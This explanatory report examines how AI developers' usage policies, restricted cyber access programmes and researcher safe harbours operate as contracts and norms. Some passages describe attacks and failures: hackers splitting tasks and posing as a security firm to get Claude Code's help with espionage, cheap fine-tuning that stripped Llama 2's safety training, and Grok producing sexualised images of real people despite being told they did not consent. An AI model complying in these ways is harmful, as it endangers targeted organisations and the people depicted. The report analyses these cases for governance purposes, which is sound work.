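# How frontier AI developers' own rules become norms: usage policies, restricted API access and partners' safety duties

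## What company rules for AI models are, and when such a rule counts as a norm

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, set their own rules on who may use these models, for what purposes and on what conditions. The best known are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Their rules appear in usage policies, customers' access terms, and agreements with organisations that resell, build on or test the models. No legislature passes these rules, but they apply to users in most countries, and other companies copy some of them.

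In September 2025 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, barred from its services any organisation controlled by companies from places it does not serve, such as China, wherever that organisation operates (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). The rule applies, for instance, where such companies own more than half of the organisation, directly or indirectly. In November 2025 Trae, a coding tool based in Singapore and owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, stopped offering Claude to its users. Chang and Hsiao, in *Anthropic bans Chinese-controlled entities from accessing Claude models*, present Trae's decision as a direct result of the rule. This is a plausible inference by the journalists, but Trae's email to users mentioned only "service adjustments", according to GMT8 Press' *Byte and Tencent's AI programming tools have both removed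 the Claude model* (2025).

### Why hosting a model gives its developer control

An AI model of this kind is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, whose values are set during training. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run, copy and alter the model. A developer that wants other people to use its model can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Or it can keep the weights on its own computers, or on a cloud provider's, and let customers use the model over a network through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a question or a document, the model processes it on those computers, and the customer receives an answer but not the weights.

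Every request to a hosted model passes through machines the host controls, so the host can set conditions on use and enforce them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists the host's powers as monitoring use, limiting the rate of requests, noticing anomalous activity, revoking a customer's access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and retiring the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all these powers over that copy. The model's safety training does not make up for the loss. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid that training in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Other researchers stripped the protections from a closed model through the customisation service its developer sold, but a host can detect such an attempt and cut the customer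 off.

Governments also lose control of a model once it has been downloaded, as Fortune (2026) points out. Several developers publish weights under licences that forbid certain uses, but they cannot see breaches or withdraw access when they learn of one. A hosted service also differs from older kinds of software because the developer can change its conditions after the sale. A customer that has built a product on the model must then accept the new conditions or rebuild.

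### From GPT-2 to structured access

Computer scientists have traditionally published their models and code. The departure from that habit can be traced fairly clearly to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version. The company said it feared misuse, such as the mass production of misleading news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This "staged release" gave outsiders some months to study the risks. Because nobody can recall published weights, it could delay access to the model but not restrict it to particular people.

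OpenAI restricted access further with GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. In June 2020 it opened an API to applicants from a waiting list but did not release the weights. It said that selling access would pay for research, that few customers had the hardware to run so large a model, and that it could shut off harmful uses when it found them. The same interface still protects both the public from some misuse and the developer's product from copying, and an outsider often cannot tell which purpose a given restriction serves.

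*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the practice and gave a rationale for it. A developer arranges "controlled, arm's length interactions" with its system instead of disseminating it, so that people can use the safe capabilities while the dangerous ones are not generally available. The developer must restrict what users do and stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the system. Both are easier when the system runs in the cloud than on a user's own hardware. Shevlane treats an AI system as a tool that people can use at a distance as well as information that they can share. If it were only information, withholding it would look like secrecy. He found early examples of the practice in 2022 and thought that both the interfaces and the institutions around them needed much more work.

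A year later Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced the choice between open and closed with six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. Solaiman had worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI before moving to Hugging Face, which hosts open models. In her account, each level involves tradeoffs, mainly between reducing risk and avoiding the concentration of power. A developer that keeps a model behind an API can prevent more harm, but it alone decides who benefits. She observed that large companies tended to keep their powerful systems closed, while organisations founded on openness released theirs.

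Toh and Jain object that structured access and the release gradient both describe choices a developer makes about its own interface. They want public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to decide which users may have which capabilities. At present, developers make most of these decisions, and what binds anyone to them is as much a legal question as a technical one.

### Public law, contract and norm

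Public law applies to people whether or not they have agreed to it, and the state enforces it. In June 2026, for example, the US Department of Commerce used its export-control powers to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic called the underlying problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, but it complied. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that the company switched both models off for everyone without trying to separate customers by nationality. The government later lifted the restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

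A contract, however, binds those who enter into it. Usage policies, which list what a model may not do for its users, get their legal force from contracts. Anthropic's terms for schools name its usage policy and its policy on supported regions, each "incorporated by reference into these Terms", so a school that accepts the terms also accepts both policies. Anthropic's consumer terms also allow use only in compliance with both policies. A customer who breaks the usage policy therefore breaks a contract, and may lose the account or, in principle, face a claim in court.

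A developer's contract can restrict the use of a model even where public law does not. In April 2026 the American bank Goldman Sachs removed its Hong Kong bankers' access to Claude after consulting Anthropic and adopting a strict interpretation of their agreement. The Standard's *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic AI source says* notes that Hong Kong has mostly stayed outside mainland China's controls on foreign models, and that the limits on use there come from the US companies themselves. Conduct can also breach a contract without breaking any law. Chinese firms allegedly kept reaching Claude through foreign subsidiaries, Microsoft's cloud and disguised connections. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, citing the Financial Times, reports that these workarounds violated Anthropic's terms but no American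 or Chinese statute. Anthropic cannot prosecute as a contracting party, so it responded by expanding its detection systems and closing accounts.

A norm guides people even when they have signed nothing. GPT-2 is a small but unusually clear example. In 2019 Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, believed he had reproduced the full model, which OpenAI was withholding, and announced that he would publish it. He had no contract with OpenAI, and no law prevented him. After talking with OpenAI's staff and others, he changed his mind, explaining that the field needed shared habits of caution before somebody built something truly dangerous. That August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers at Brown University, did publish a replica, along with reasons why release would help people counter abuse. All three felt they owed an explanation in light of OpenAI's restraint, though it did not bind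 them.

A usage policy is a contract, so it has legal force against the customer who accepted it, but none against a rival developer, a stranger who obtains the model's output, or anybody running a different model. Flow-down terms require a customer to impose the same rule on its own customers, but those customers must still agree to it. People often describe company rules for AI as having no formal legal force, which is true of norms but only partly true of contracts.

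### Three older ideas about rules without a state

*Self-regulation* means that a company or an industry writes, applies and enforces rules for itself. Neil Gunningham and Joseph Rees (1997), in *Industry Self-Regulation*, examine the collective form, in which the members of an industry set standards and police one another, often with oversight from a public authority. American brokers, for example, answer to a private body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which answers to the federal securities regulator. Supporters cite speed and expert knowledge, while critics say that an organisation that polices itself has an interest in hiding its failures. Most frontier developers' rules fit the term awkwardly, because each company writes its own and a usage policy mainly governs customers' conduct rather than the company's. The term better fits a developer's promises about how it will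 train and test its models.

The term *soft law* comes from the study of treaties. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal rate international arrangements on three dimensions: obligation (whether the rule legally binds), precision (how exactly it specifies conduct) and delegation (whether the parties have handed interpretation and enforcement to someone else). Hard law is strong on all three, while soft law is weaker on at least one. They argue that states often choose soft law deliberately, because it is easier to negotiate and leaves room to learn. By these measures, Anthropic's regional rule legally binds those who signed, and its 50% ownership threshold is as precise as many statutes. The rule is weak on delegation. When Goldman Sachs wanted to know what its contract meant for Hong Kong, for example, it consulted Anthropic, which had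 written the rule.

Benjamin Cashore's *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance* (2002) examines market-driven private governance. Its leading case is forest certification, in which the Forest Stewardship Council, a private body, sets standards for logging without any authority from government. Timber companies comply because buyers further down the supply chain ask for certified wood, and the scheme lasts only as long as enough companies and environmental groups regard it as legitimate. AI developers' rules also draw their strength from the market, but there the producer of a scarce good imposes the rules on its customers. The council also gives environmental and social groups votes alongside business, while an AI developer's customers have no vote on its usage policy. If Cashore is right that such systems depend on outsiders' approval, the customers' lack of a vote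 is a weakness, and it would be most apparent once they had other suppliers to choose from.

### How a norm forms, and how to recognise one

The standard account of how norms develop is Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and they argue that norms develop in three stages. Their examples include women's suffrage and the laws of war.

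In the first stage, *emergence*, people with strong convictions, whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade others that some conduct is right or wrong. If they win over a critical mass, which among states has rarely been less than a third, the norm reaches a tipping point and a *cascade* follows. Actors then adopt it largely because their peers have, and because they care about their legitimacy, reputation and self-esteem. In the last stage, *internalisation*, which many norms never reach, the norm becomes so ordinary that people stop debating it. Professional training, bureaucratic routine and often law sustain it.

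The theory needs some care when it moves from states to companies. There are nearly two hundred states and perhaps half a dozen frontier developers, so a third of the field could be two firms with the same lawyers' advice. Companies also copy each other for plain commercial reasons. What does carry over is Finnemore and Sikkink's way of finding norms in the evidence. Nobody can observe a norm directly, but norms lead people to justify what they do, and the justifications leave a record. Three questions follow for any company rule:

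1. Do others adopt the rule although it does not bind them?
2. Do people criticise departures from the rule, or do those who depart justify themselves by reference to it?
3. Does the rule survive when it costs its author something?

A cascade consists of adoption, so a rule that nobody else adopts has not got beyond emergence. Adoption alone proves little, though, because two companies can respond separately to the same pressure. In the autumn of 2026, for example, Anthropic restated its regional rule and, within two weeks, OpenAI announced that it would review outside services that pass its models on to users. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) compares the two announcements, which set different rules about different things. The question about criticism and justification therefore serves to separate a shared standard from a coincidence. The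 question about cost is needed because a profitable rule looks exactly like a norm until following it stops being profitable. The restraint over GPT-2 did well on adoption and justification, at least among a handful of researchers, but OpenAI was not selling the model in 2019 and gave up little by holding it back.

Anthropic's regional rule shows nearly the opposite pattern. A lawyer quoted by TRT World in September 2025 called it the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company, and there was little sign of a second. KrASIA's *ByteDance app drops Anthropic's Claude models* (2025) reported that when Trae dropped Claude, it said it would rely on models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Goldman's bankers in Hong Kong kept ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. In July 2026 Anthropic still described itself as the only frontier company with such a rule, according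 to the Free Press Journal.

There is little evidence on criticism and justification. In its announcement, Anthropic writes like a norm entrepreneur, arguing that "responsible AI companies can and should take decisive action" so that the technology serves the interests of the United States and its allies. But when Trae emailed its users that Claude was no longer available, it recommended GPT-5 and Gemini by name, which suggests little stigma for Trae or its remaining American suppliers.

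The rule best meets the criterion of cost. When Anthropic announced the change, it put the lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", and it has not backed down. The version in force since 12 November 2026 covers a Russian company's employees even when they work in a country where Claude is available, and it extends to cloud platforms and authorised resellers, as Vedomosti's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) explains. It is less certain how much revenue the company has lost because of its rules. Its share prospectus, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) summarises, attributes an estimated 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to customers who broke any of its rules, including but not limited to the regional ones. Anthropic received that revenue while the rules were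 in force, so it had not yet borne their full cost.

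## Usage policies: what they forbid and how they are enforced

A frontier developer sets out most of its rules for customers' conduct in its usage policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counts 17 pages in the downloadable version and four earlier versions since September 2023. The policy applies to anyone who submits inputs to Claude, whether through Anthropic's own apps, the API, a cloud provider or another company's product. Most of the policy bans certain uses for everyone. The rest sets conditions on uses that could harm someone's health, finances or legal rights, and adds a few lighter duties, such as telling people when they are chatting with a machine.

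### Bans for every user

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* groups its bans into 15 sections. Many of the bans cover acts that are crimes in most countries, such as producing child abuse material, spreading malware or running frauds. Others are the company's own choices and forbid conduct that is legal in many places, such as erotic chat with the model.

The 2026 version extends the weapons ban to software. Users may not write or operate programs for targeting or fire control, or mount weapons on drones or other unmanned vehicles. According to The Insider's *Anthropic запретила грубое общение с ИИ Claude* (2026), Anthropic explained that people had repeatedly tried to use Claude for weapons-control software. The ban covers lawful weapons too, so a licensed arms manufacturer that had Claude write missile-guidance code would break its contract without breaking the law. It could still use Claude for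 payroll, because Anthropic restricts specific uses rather than whole industries.

One line of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bars the development, procurement or use of weapons, including conventional ones. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), OpenAI reportedly deleted a ban on "military and warfare" in January 2024 to make partnerships with militaries easier. National-security customers now need OpenAI's approval. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, adopted a much narrower acceptable use policy in January 2025, which named only weapons of mass destruction.

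Anthropic's surveillance rules depend largely on consent. They forbid using Claude to track a person's location, communications or online activity without that person's consent, or to improve tools that do so. A bank may screen its account holders for fraud if they have agreed. The rules are stricter for police forces, which may use Claude for legal research but not to suggest whom to investigate, arrest or charge.

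OpenAI's corresponding list follows the prohibited practices in the European Union's AI Act, in places almost word for word. For example, OpenAI forbids predicting whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on" personal traits or profiling, which does not rule out predictions that also use other evidence. Anthropic bans predictive policing without that qualification.

A new section of Anthropic's usage policy on deceptive campaigns combines rules previously scattered across its provisions on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The section applies equally to a propaganda office and a shop that writes its own reviews. It also covers the newer trick of setting up a network of supposedly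 independent websites that repeat the same claim, so that search engines and AI systems treat it as corroborated.

Anthropic loosened its rules on ordinary politics while tightening those on deceit. In early 2024, Klyman found that the company banned political uses such as campaigning. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* of August 2025 still barred targeting voters, but the company dropped that ban too in the 2026 version. Business Today gives voter information in different languages as an example of what the change permits. Anthropic still bans deceptive targeting and misuse of personal data.

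Under its *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, OpenAI still bans using its services to produce campaign messages at scale or to work out which voter should receive which message. A campaign that wants to send one letter to young tenants and another to pensioners may generate both with Claude, as long as the contents are true and it has not misused anyone's data. It may not do this with ChatGPT, even if a member of staff checks every letter before it goes out.

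Three of the largest developers have not arrived at a shared standard on political campaigning. OpenAI wants to give the public and governments "more time to adapt to AI", which implies that easy mass persuasion is a problem in itself. Anthropic now objects only to deception and the misuse of data. Google had no ban on political campaigning in 2024, according to Klyman.

The provision that drew the most headlines is a single line prohibiting "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Anthropic does not claim that Claude can suffer. When it allowed some models to end abusive conversations in August 2025, it said it was highly uncertain about their moral status and described the feature as a precaution with little downside. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* reports that ending the conversation will remain the main sanction, and that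 ordinary frustration, model testing and dark fiction are still permitted. Those exemptions appear in the company's explanations but not in the provision itself, and Anthropic has published no full definition of abuse, so users have to rely on its stated intentions to know where the limit lies.

### Conditions on high-risk uses

Anthropic sets conditions on using Claude to help make decisions about people in 11 areas, including medicine, credit, insurance, housing, employment and immigration status. A qualified person must review the model's recommendation before it reaches the individual or takes effect, and must have the authority to change it. The individual must also be told that AI helped produce the recommendation.

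If Claude ranks the applicants for a flat, for instance, the letting agent must review the ranking and tell the applicants that AI was used. These conditions do not apply if Claude only gives general information, such as how credit checks work, or if the software follows a fixed formula and the model does not assess the person.

The policy also lets an insurer, where the law allows, pay a claim in full on Claude's recommendation without human review, but a person must review any refusal or reduced payment. The same rule applies to public benefits. This lets organisations automate much of their routine work while keeping people involved in the decisions that applicants are most likely to contest. How much protection it gives depends on what counts as "meaningful" review when a clerk has hundreds of recommendations to get through. Anthropic can see the text a customer sends to Claude, but it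 usually cannot see how the clerk reviews Claude's recommendations.

Under new conditions, Claude may control equipment that can injure people, such as a delivery robot, an industrial press or a drug pump, without a person approving each action. But a qualified operator must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and it must go into a safe state if the connection to Anthropic fails. Limits on speed, force or dose must be built into the equipment or a separate controller, so that a mistaken output from the model cannot override them. The conditions do not apply to household devices that can cause nothing worse than discomfort or inconvenience.

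Rijo notes that the 2025 version listed automatically generated content for publication as a high-risk use that required human review and disclosure, and that the new version no longer lists it.

Other developers take a similar approach to decisions about people. OpenAI forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions without human review and names 12 sensitive areas, including migration and critical infrastructure. The December 2024 version of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* bars automated decisions that materially harm individual rights in fields such as employment, healthcare and housing unless a human supervises them. These rules look more like a common norm than the rules on campaigning do. However, the EU's AI Act also lists high-risk uses and requires human oversight, so companies that sell in Europe could have arrived at similar rules without copying one another.

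### Exceptions and changes

Anthropic and OpenAI both vary their rules for some customers. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with "certain governmental customers" to suit their mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. The US Department of Defense still objected to two of Anthropic's bans in early 2026. OpenAI grants exceptions to particular partners case by case, considering who the partner is, what it plans to do and how it will comply. Outsiders seldom see the resulting contracts, and Klyman observed in 2024 that they could not tell how far such agreements changed the published policies. A published ban is good evidence of what an ordinary customer may not do, but weaker evidence of what the developer permits a ministry or a large partner.

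A developer can also change the rules for all its users. Anthropic published its present policy on 8 October 2026, 35 days before it took effect, and OpenAI gave 30 days' notice of its latest revision. The changelog attached to OpenAI's policy shows how much the rules can change. In 2021 customers who built an application on GPT-3 had to meet detailed requirements for each kind of use, and OpenAI banned some products altogether, such as automatic tweet writers. Until October 2022 customers had to submit an application and wait for approval. By early November they no longer had to register it, and OpenAI relied on monitoring to catch violations. It released ChatGPT later that month. A company with a waiting list may be able to inspect applications before launch, but it is hard to see how one with hundreds of millions of users could do so.

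### How thirty policies compared in 2024

In early 2024, Klyman, a researcher at Stanford and Harvard, collected the usage policies of 30 developers from standalone documents, terms of service and the licences of open-weight models. He read each policy line by line, listed every distinct use that any of them prohibited, and recorded which policies expressly mentioned each one. The list had 127 categories.

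Anthropic's policy mentioned 69 of these, more than any other. OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere mentioned 46 each, and the search company Perplexity mentioned 12. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, harm to children in 21, and weapons and surveillance in seven. The two Chinese developers, Baidu and DeepSeek, also forbade users to subvert state power or damage the state's honour, using language from Chinese regulations.

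Klyman suspects that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to an assessment of harm, since more policies named misinformation than child abuse material. The counts are weak evidence for this because all 30 policies prohibited illegal content in general terms, which covers child abuse material even where a policy did not mention it.

Klyman measured the similarity of two policies as the share of the 127 categories on which they agreed, counting a category that neither mentioned as agreement. This makes short policies look alike. The American AI company Together prohibited seven categories, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi prohibited six. Even if their lists had nothing in common, the two policies would agree on 114 categories and score 0.90.

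A low score between two long policies is more informative. Anthropic's policy scored below 0.6 with Meta's, which listed 44 categories, so the two had at most 31 bans in common. Many developers had usage policies by then, but they had not settled on what to forbid. Dozens of others had no policy for their models. xAI, for instance, had released the weights of Grok-1 under a licence without restrictions on use.

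Some restrictions concern competition more than safety. Six of the 30 developers expressly barred customers from training other models on their outputs, and 16 more barred them from using the model to build a competing service. Anthropic still requires permission for training on Claude's outputs. OpenAI spelled out its ban in much greater detail in October 2026, and it now covers grading, ranking and filtering a rival's training data as well as generating it. The company argues that training on its outputs can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. This concern is reasonable, but the ban applies only to models meant as alternatives to OpenAI's own, so it would not cover a dangerous model that did not compete with them. This suggests that the ban is at least partly meant to protect OpenAI's business.

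In *Private Ordering and Generative AI*, Lilian Edwards and colleagues (2024) looked at providers' terms and conditions more broadly, focusing on copyright and data protection. Their pilot study covered terms in use between January and March 2023, from providers that varied in size, country and type of output. They found that providers presented themselves as neutral intermediaries, like search engines or social networks, although their models generate the content. Edwards and colleagues call this a "platformisation paradigm". The user typically owned the output and bore the risk that it infringed somebody's rights.

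Klyman makes a related criticism, that usage policies are partly a way to shift responsibility to users. Meta's Llama licences, for example, oblige users to cover Meta's losses if a third party sues over their use of the model. He thinks shifting responsibility works tolerably well for businesses with cautious lawyers but badly for some individuals. A ban on generating self-harm content makes sense for someone who wants to spread it, but much less for a person in crisis who has turned to the model for help.

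### From a flagged request to a closed account

Enforcement usually begins with classifiers, automated systems that score a request or an answer for signs of a forbidden use. In an April 2026 update, Anthropic said that it uses them to help enforce its election rules. When the score is high enough, the system can block the answer before the user sees it. Under the new policy, a block does not by itself mean the user has broken a rule. Classifiers also block legitimate work, because a specialist testing her employer's network may send much the same requests as an intruder. Anthropic lets customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards.

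Since a single request often reveals little, developers also look at how an account behaves over time. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against roughly thirty organisations. The hackers divided the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, investigated for ten days and closed the accounts as it identified them. By then the group had broken into a few of its targets.

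After reviewing an account, Anthropic may warn the user, slow down or limit the account, suspend it or close it. The threshold for acting has changed. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) allowed the company to issue a warning or change a customer's safety settings if it discovered a violation. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) and the 2025 version allowed it to act if it learned of one. Now it may act if it suspects one, as Rijo points out. He presents the warning as a new and milder option, although the 2023 policy already provided for it.

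The lower threshold makes sense against attackers, who can do a great deal of damage while a developer gathers proof. But it also means that an innocent business can lose access before it has a chance to contest the decision. The law firm Marks & Clerk warns in *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) that a company with a chatbot built on Claude may be put at risk by its own users' behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI also report child sexual abuse material to outside authorities.

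A user who disagrees with a sanction can appeal. OpenAI invites appeals in its usage policy and promises to correct mistakes. Anthropic also accepts appeals, though its usage policy does not mention them. In both cases, the company that wrote the rule and imposed the sanction also decides the appeal.

### What developers disclose about enforcement

Outsiders have never had much information about how often developers enforce their usage policies. Klyman found that three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and two gave users a justification when taking action against them.

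Newer measurements do not suggest steady improvement. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, rates developers on 100 indicators covering subjects from training data to the effects of their models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025, when xAI and the image company Midjourney received 14 each. The compilers changed many indicators between the last two editions, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test. The score also covers many subjects other than enforcement.

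Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many of them succeed. These totals are useful, but they do not show how strictly the company enforces each rule.

Threat reports give more detail about fewer cases. According to The Insider, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that staff and contractors of Russian state media had used Claude to prepare material for RIA Novosti, Sputnik and RT, and that it had blocked four such accounts. It also described a Russia-linked influence operation in the Central African Republic that published pro-Russian and anti-French articles. OpenAI has reported that Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in American media, according to Hindustan Times.

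Such reports help other companies recognise the same methods, and they can lead to new rules. Anthropic cites its September report as a reason for the section on deceptive campaigns. But each company chooses which of the operations it caught to describe, and readers do not learn how many it missed or how many innocent users its detection methods flagged. After the 2025 espionage report, security specialists complained that Anthropic had not published technical indicators, such as network addresses, that potential victims could use to check their systems.

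Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, published in October 2026, reports how common violations of the company's election rules are. In an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week, about 0.51% of US conversations on the consumer app concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% broke the election rules. If the second percentage refers to the whole sample, it represents about five conversations.

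The result is reassuring about ordinary users but is little evidence about organised deception. People who run networks of fake accounts may prefer the API to the consumer app, and a request for a lively comment about a candidate looks harmless unless you know it will be posted under a false name. Anthropic's share prospectus gives a very different impression, attributing 5% to 7% of revenue to rule-breakers. The two figures are compatible, because the prospectus figure measures revenue instead of conversations and is not limited to elections, but anyone who saw only one of them would be misled.

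### The Grok images

Violations of xAI's acceptable use policy for Grok were publicly visible. The policy forbade users to depict people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner" or to sexualise children. In late December 2025 the social network X, which xAI owned, made it easy to have Grok alter photographs posted there. Within days, users were replying to women's photographs and asking Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. Some of the photographs showed minors.

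The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in those 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group used a broad definition that included people in swimwear or underwear, and it did not establish how many images altered a real person's photograph without consent. The New York Times, using a different method, estimated that Grok had made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

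Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote in early January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. On 9 January X limited the image function in replies to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of images, but subscribers could still make them. On 14 January it announced technical measures to stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. These measures were only partly effective. When Reuters reporters later tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, it produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 requests, in many cases after they had told it that the person did not consent.

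Governments began responding before the second change. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January, and the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. They all relied on public law and did not need xAI's usage policy to make their cases.

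Grok posted the images under its own name on its developer's network, so xAI did not face the difficulty in detecting misuse that contributes to most enforcement failures. It could also have made the system refuse such requests from the start. The written rule addressed users, as did Musk's first response. Edwards and Klyman had both warned that contracts let providers shift responsibility in this way. The public criticism shows that people expected an AI company to prevent such images whatever its contract with users said. In that sense a norm existed, but it had little effect on xAI until regulators intervened.

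### Researchers and safe harbours

Independent researchers could study the Grok images because X had published them. Conversations with most chatbots are private, so researchers have to open an account and test the model themselves. To find out whether a model will explain how to make a weapon, a researcher must ask it to, which the usage policy forbids. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and circumvention of its safeguards, although it permits model evaluation and benchmarking. Anthropic prohibits attempts to bypass its safeguards without its prior authorisation. Both rules apply to university laboratories that have not asked first as well as to criminals.

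Some researchers have lost accounts over such work. Reid Southen, a film concept artist, found that Midjourney would reproduce recognisable scenes from well-known films, and the company banned him while he was investigating. Lawsuits are rarer, but in 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, alleging among other things that the group had broken its terms of service by collecting posts for research on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its criticism. A small research team without lawyers might have dropped the project. Nobody knows how much research these risks have prevented, because people who decide against a study seldom announce it.

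Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reviewed the policies of seven major developers and found that none gave researchers a comprehensive exemption, as Klyman also notes. They propose two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow accepted rules for reporting what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts. The second promise matters because a suspension stops a study immediately, whether or not anyone goes to court. Several hundred researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

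A criminal can claim to be a researcher, so several developers run access programmes for researchers they choose to trust. But a company may be slow to admit its harshest critics. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent organisations could vet applicants instead, or that developers could review suspensions through a transparent appeals process. Either arrangement would leave some risk of abuse. That risk is probably modest for tests that ask a model for widely available information, and larger in fields such as biological weapons, where the answer itself could be dangerous.

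Computer security went through a similar dispute. Many software companies now promise not to sue researchers who report vulnerabilities responsibly. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs such reporting programmes, published a model safe harbour for AI research that developers can adopt. Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the ban on circumventing technical protections, so that they could test generative models for bias and other harms. In October 2024 the Office recommended against it, largely because it thought the obstacles came from the companies' terms of service and account bans, which copyright law does not control.

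## Restricted API access: how developers decide who may use a model

Anthropic and OpenAI each have one usage policy for ordinary customers, but they offer some models or capabilities only to people and organisations that meet certain conditions. This is called restricted access. In 2026 the two companies used it mainly for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need the same skills. Defenders often confirm a suspected vulnerability, a flaw that could let an intruder into a system, by writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. An intruder would ask for the same code, so the developer looks for evidence about the user.

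### One request, step by step

Suppose a security specialist at a water company suspects that strangers can get past the password check on its customer website. She wants an OpenAI model to write an exploit that proves it. OpenAI handles such work through a programme called Daybreak, and OpenAI's help pages describe most of the process.

OpenAI first checks who is applying. An individual applicant must be at least 18, pay for a plan and protect her account with a physical security key, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that she must show government ID and pass a know-your-customer check, like those banks carry out. If her employer applies instead, an administrator submits the application, and OpenAI may ask about the company's security work and how it plans to use the model.

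A passport check can show that a real person owns the account, and the security key makes a stolen password much less useful to a thief. Neither can show what the user intends, since criminals and foreign intelligence officers can also have valid passports. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access*, its application form for organisations, that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

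The check can also exclude people it should admit. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a self-described security researcher reported passing the ID check but still being refused. The researcher said Anthropic had approved them immediately. This account is unverified, but according to OpenAI's guide, its support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI once found a fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individuals and invited them to reapply, without guaranteeing approval.

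OpenAI approves a particular account or organisation only for particular models. If the specialist's company uses the API, her software must send a key from an approved project, name a model the company may use and explicitly request Daybreak, because the reduced restrictions are off by default. For GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialised model, the request must also come from an approved network address. Because these checks verify the account rather than the person using it, an intruder who had taken over her computer might pass all of them.

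Developers then screen requests. OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests and adds classifiers, some of which examine the model's internal activity as well as the text. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also looks across conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Screening can estimate how closely a request resembles an attack, but it cannot establish that the water company owns the website. The specialist may claim to have permission, but so did the hackers who told Claude in 2025 that they worked for a legitimate security firm.

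If the system allows the request, she gets her exploit. Otherwise the model may decline, or the system may block the request, slow it down or send it to a less risky fallback model. The fallback model can still give an honest user a useful answer, though perhaps not the one she asked for.

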